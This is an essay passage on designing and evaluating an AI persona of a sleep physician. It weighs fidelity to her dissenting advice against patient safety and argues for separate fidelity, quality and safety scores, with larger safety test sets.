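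There are real arguments for giving Vale's answer. The patient asked for Vale's advice, and her disagreements with other doctors are the main reason to have a persona of her. A model that corrected her whenever she differed from the consensus would also remove her advice about dim light, which may be good. Medical consensus has been wrong before, and dissenting experts have sometimes been the first to notice. The model may also misjudge the evidence. And some users want the expert's mistakes included, such as a historian who questions a persona of Darwin to learn what he believed.

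But Vale's patient wants to sleep, not to study Vale, and she can't tell that this piece of advice is one of the bad ones. The persona can also repeat the mistake to hundreds of people, while Vale in her consulting room might notice that a patient was unsteady on her feet. Vale presumably wouldn't want to harm anyone and would probably change her mind if she saw the evidence, so repeating her old advice isn't obviously faithful to her.

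The last argument, that Vale would agree if she knew, is the most attractive, but builders should be careful with it because they can use it to justify any change they want to make. They can treat it as a fact about Vale only after someone has shown her the evidence and she has agreed.

It is better to settle such conflicts before a patient asks. Another sleep physician reads Vale's manual and marks advice that conflicts with good evidence, and Vale responds to each point. If she changes her mind, the staff update the manual. If she doesn't and the risk is small, the persona can give her view and add, in the clinic's name, that most doctors disagree. If the advice is dangerous, the persona shouldn't give it, even with a warning, because some patients will skip the warning. It can say that the clinic doesn't pass on Vale's advice about this drug and refer the patient to a doctor. This makes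 the persona less complete, but it doesn't attribute to Vale anything she never said.

### Separate scores for fidelity, quality and safety

Here are four possible replies to the woman of 72:

| Reply | Fidelity | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the antihistamine | High | Low | Fails |
| Says in Vale's name that one bad night needs no treatment | Low | High | Passes |
| Says the clinic doesn't pass on Vale's advice about this drug, and that one bad night needs no treatment | Not scored | High | Passes |
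| Recommends a lavender pillow spray in Vale's name | Low | Low | Passes |

A single score would hide the differences between these replies, which need different remedies. The first reply shows that Vale's own advice needs correcting. The second is good advice wrongly attributed to Vale, and misattribution was also part of Angwin's complaint about Grammarly. The third deliberately gives up some coverage, so the staff should report how often this happens and not count it as a failed imitation. The fourth shows that the persona needs work.

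Fidelity and quality should also be scored by different people. Vale is the authority on fidelity, but she is a poor judge of whether her own advice is good. To score quality, the clinic needs other physicians who don't know whose advice they are reading, and eventually records of whether patients slept better. Those physicians may mark down the dim-light advice just because it's unusual, so they should say what evidence they are relying on.

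Safety shouldn't be measured as an average. A persona that gives 59 safe replies out of 60 scores 98 per cent, even if the other reply tells a patient who wakes gasping to read a book and leaves their apnoea untreated. Even 60 safe replies out of 60 would be weak evidence, because when a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of replies, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 5 per cent for 60 replies and 1 per cent for 300. The clinic therefore needs a separate, much larger set of questions about snoring, falls, drugs and driving, and somebody has to read every answer.
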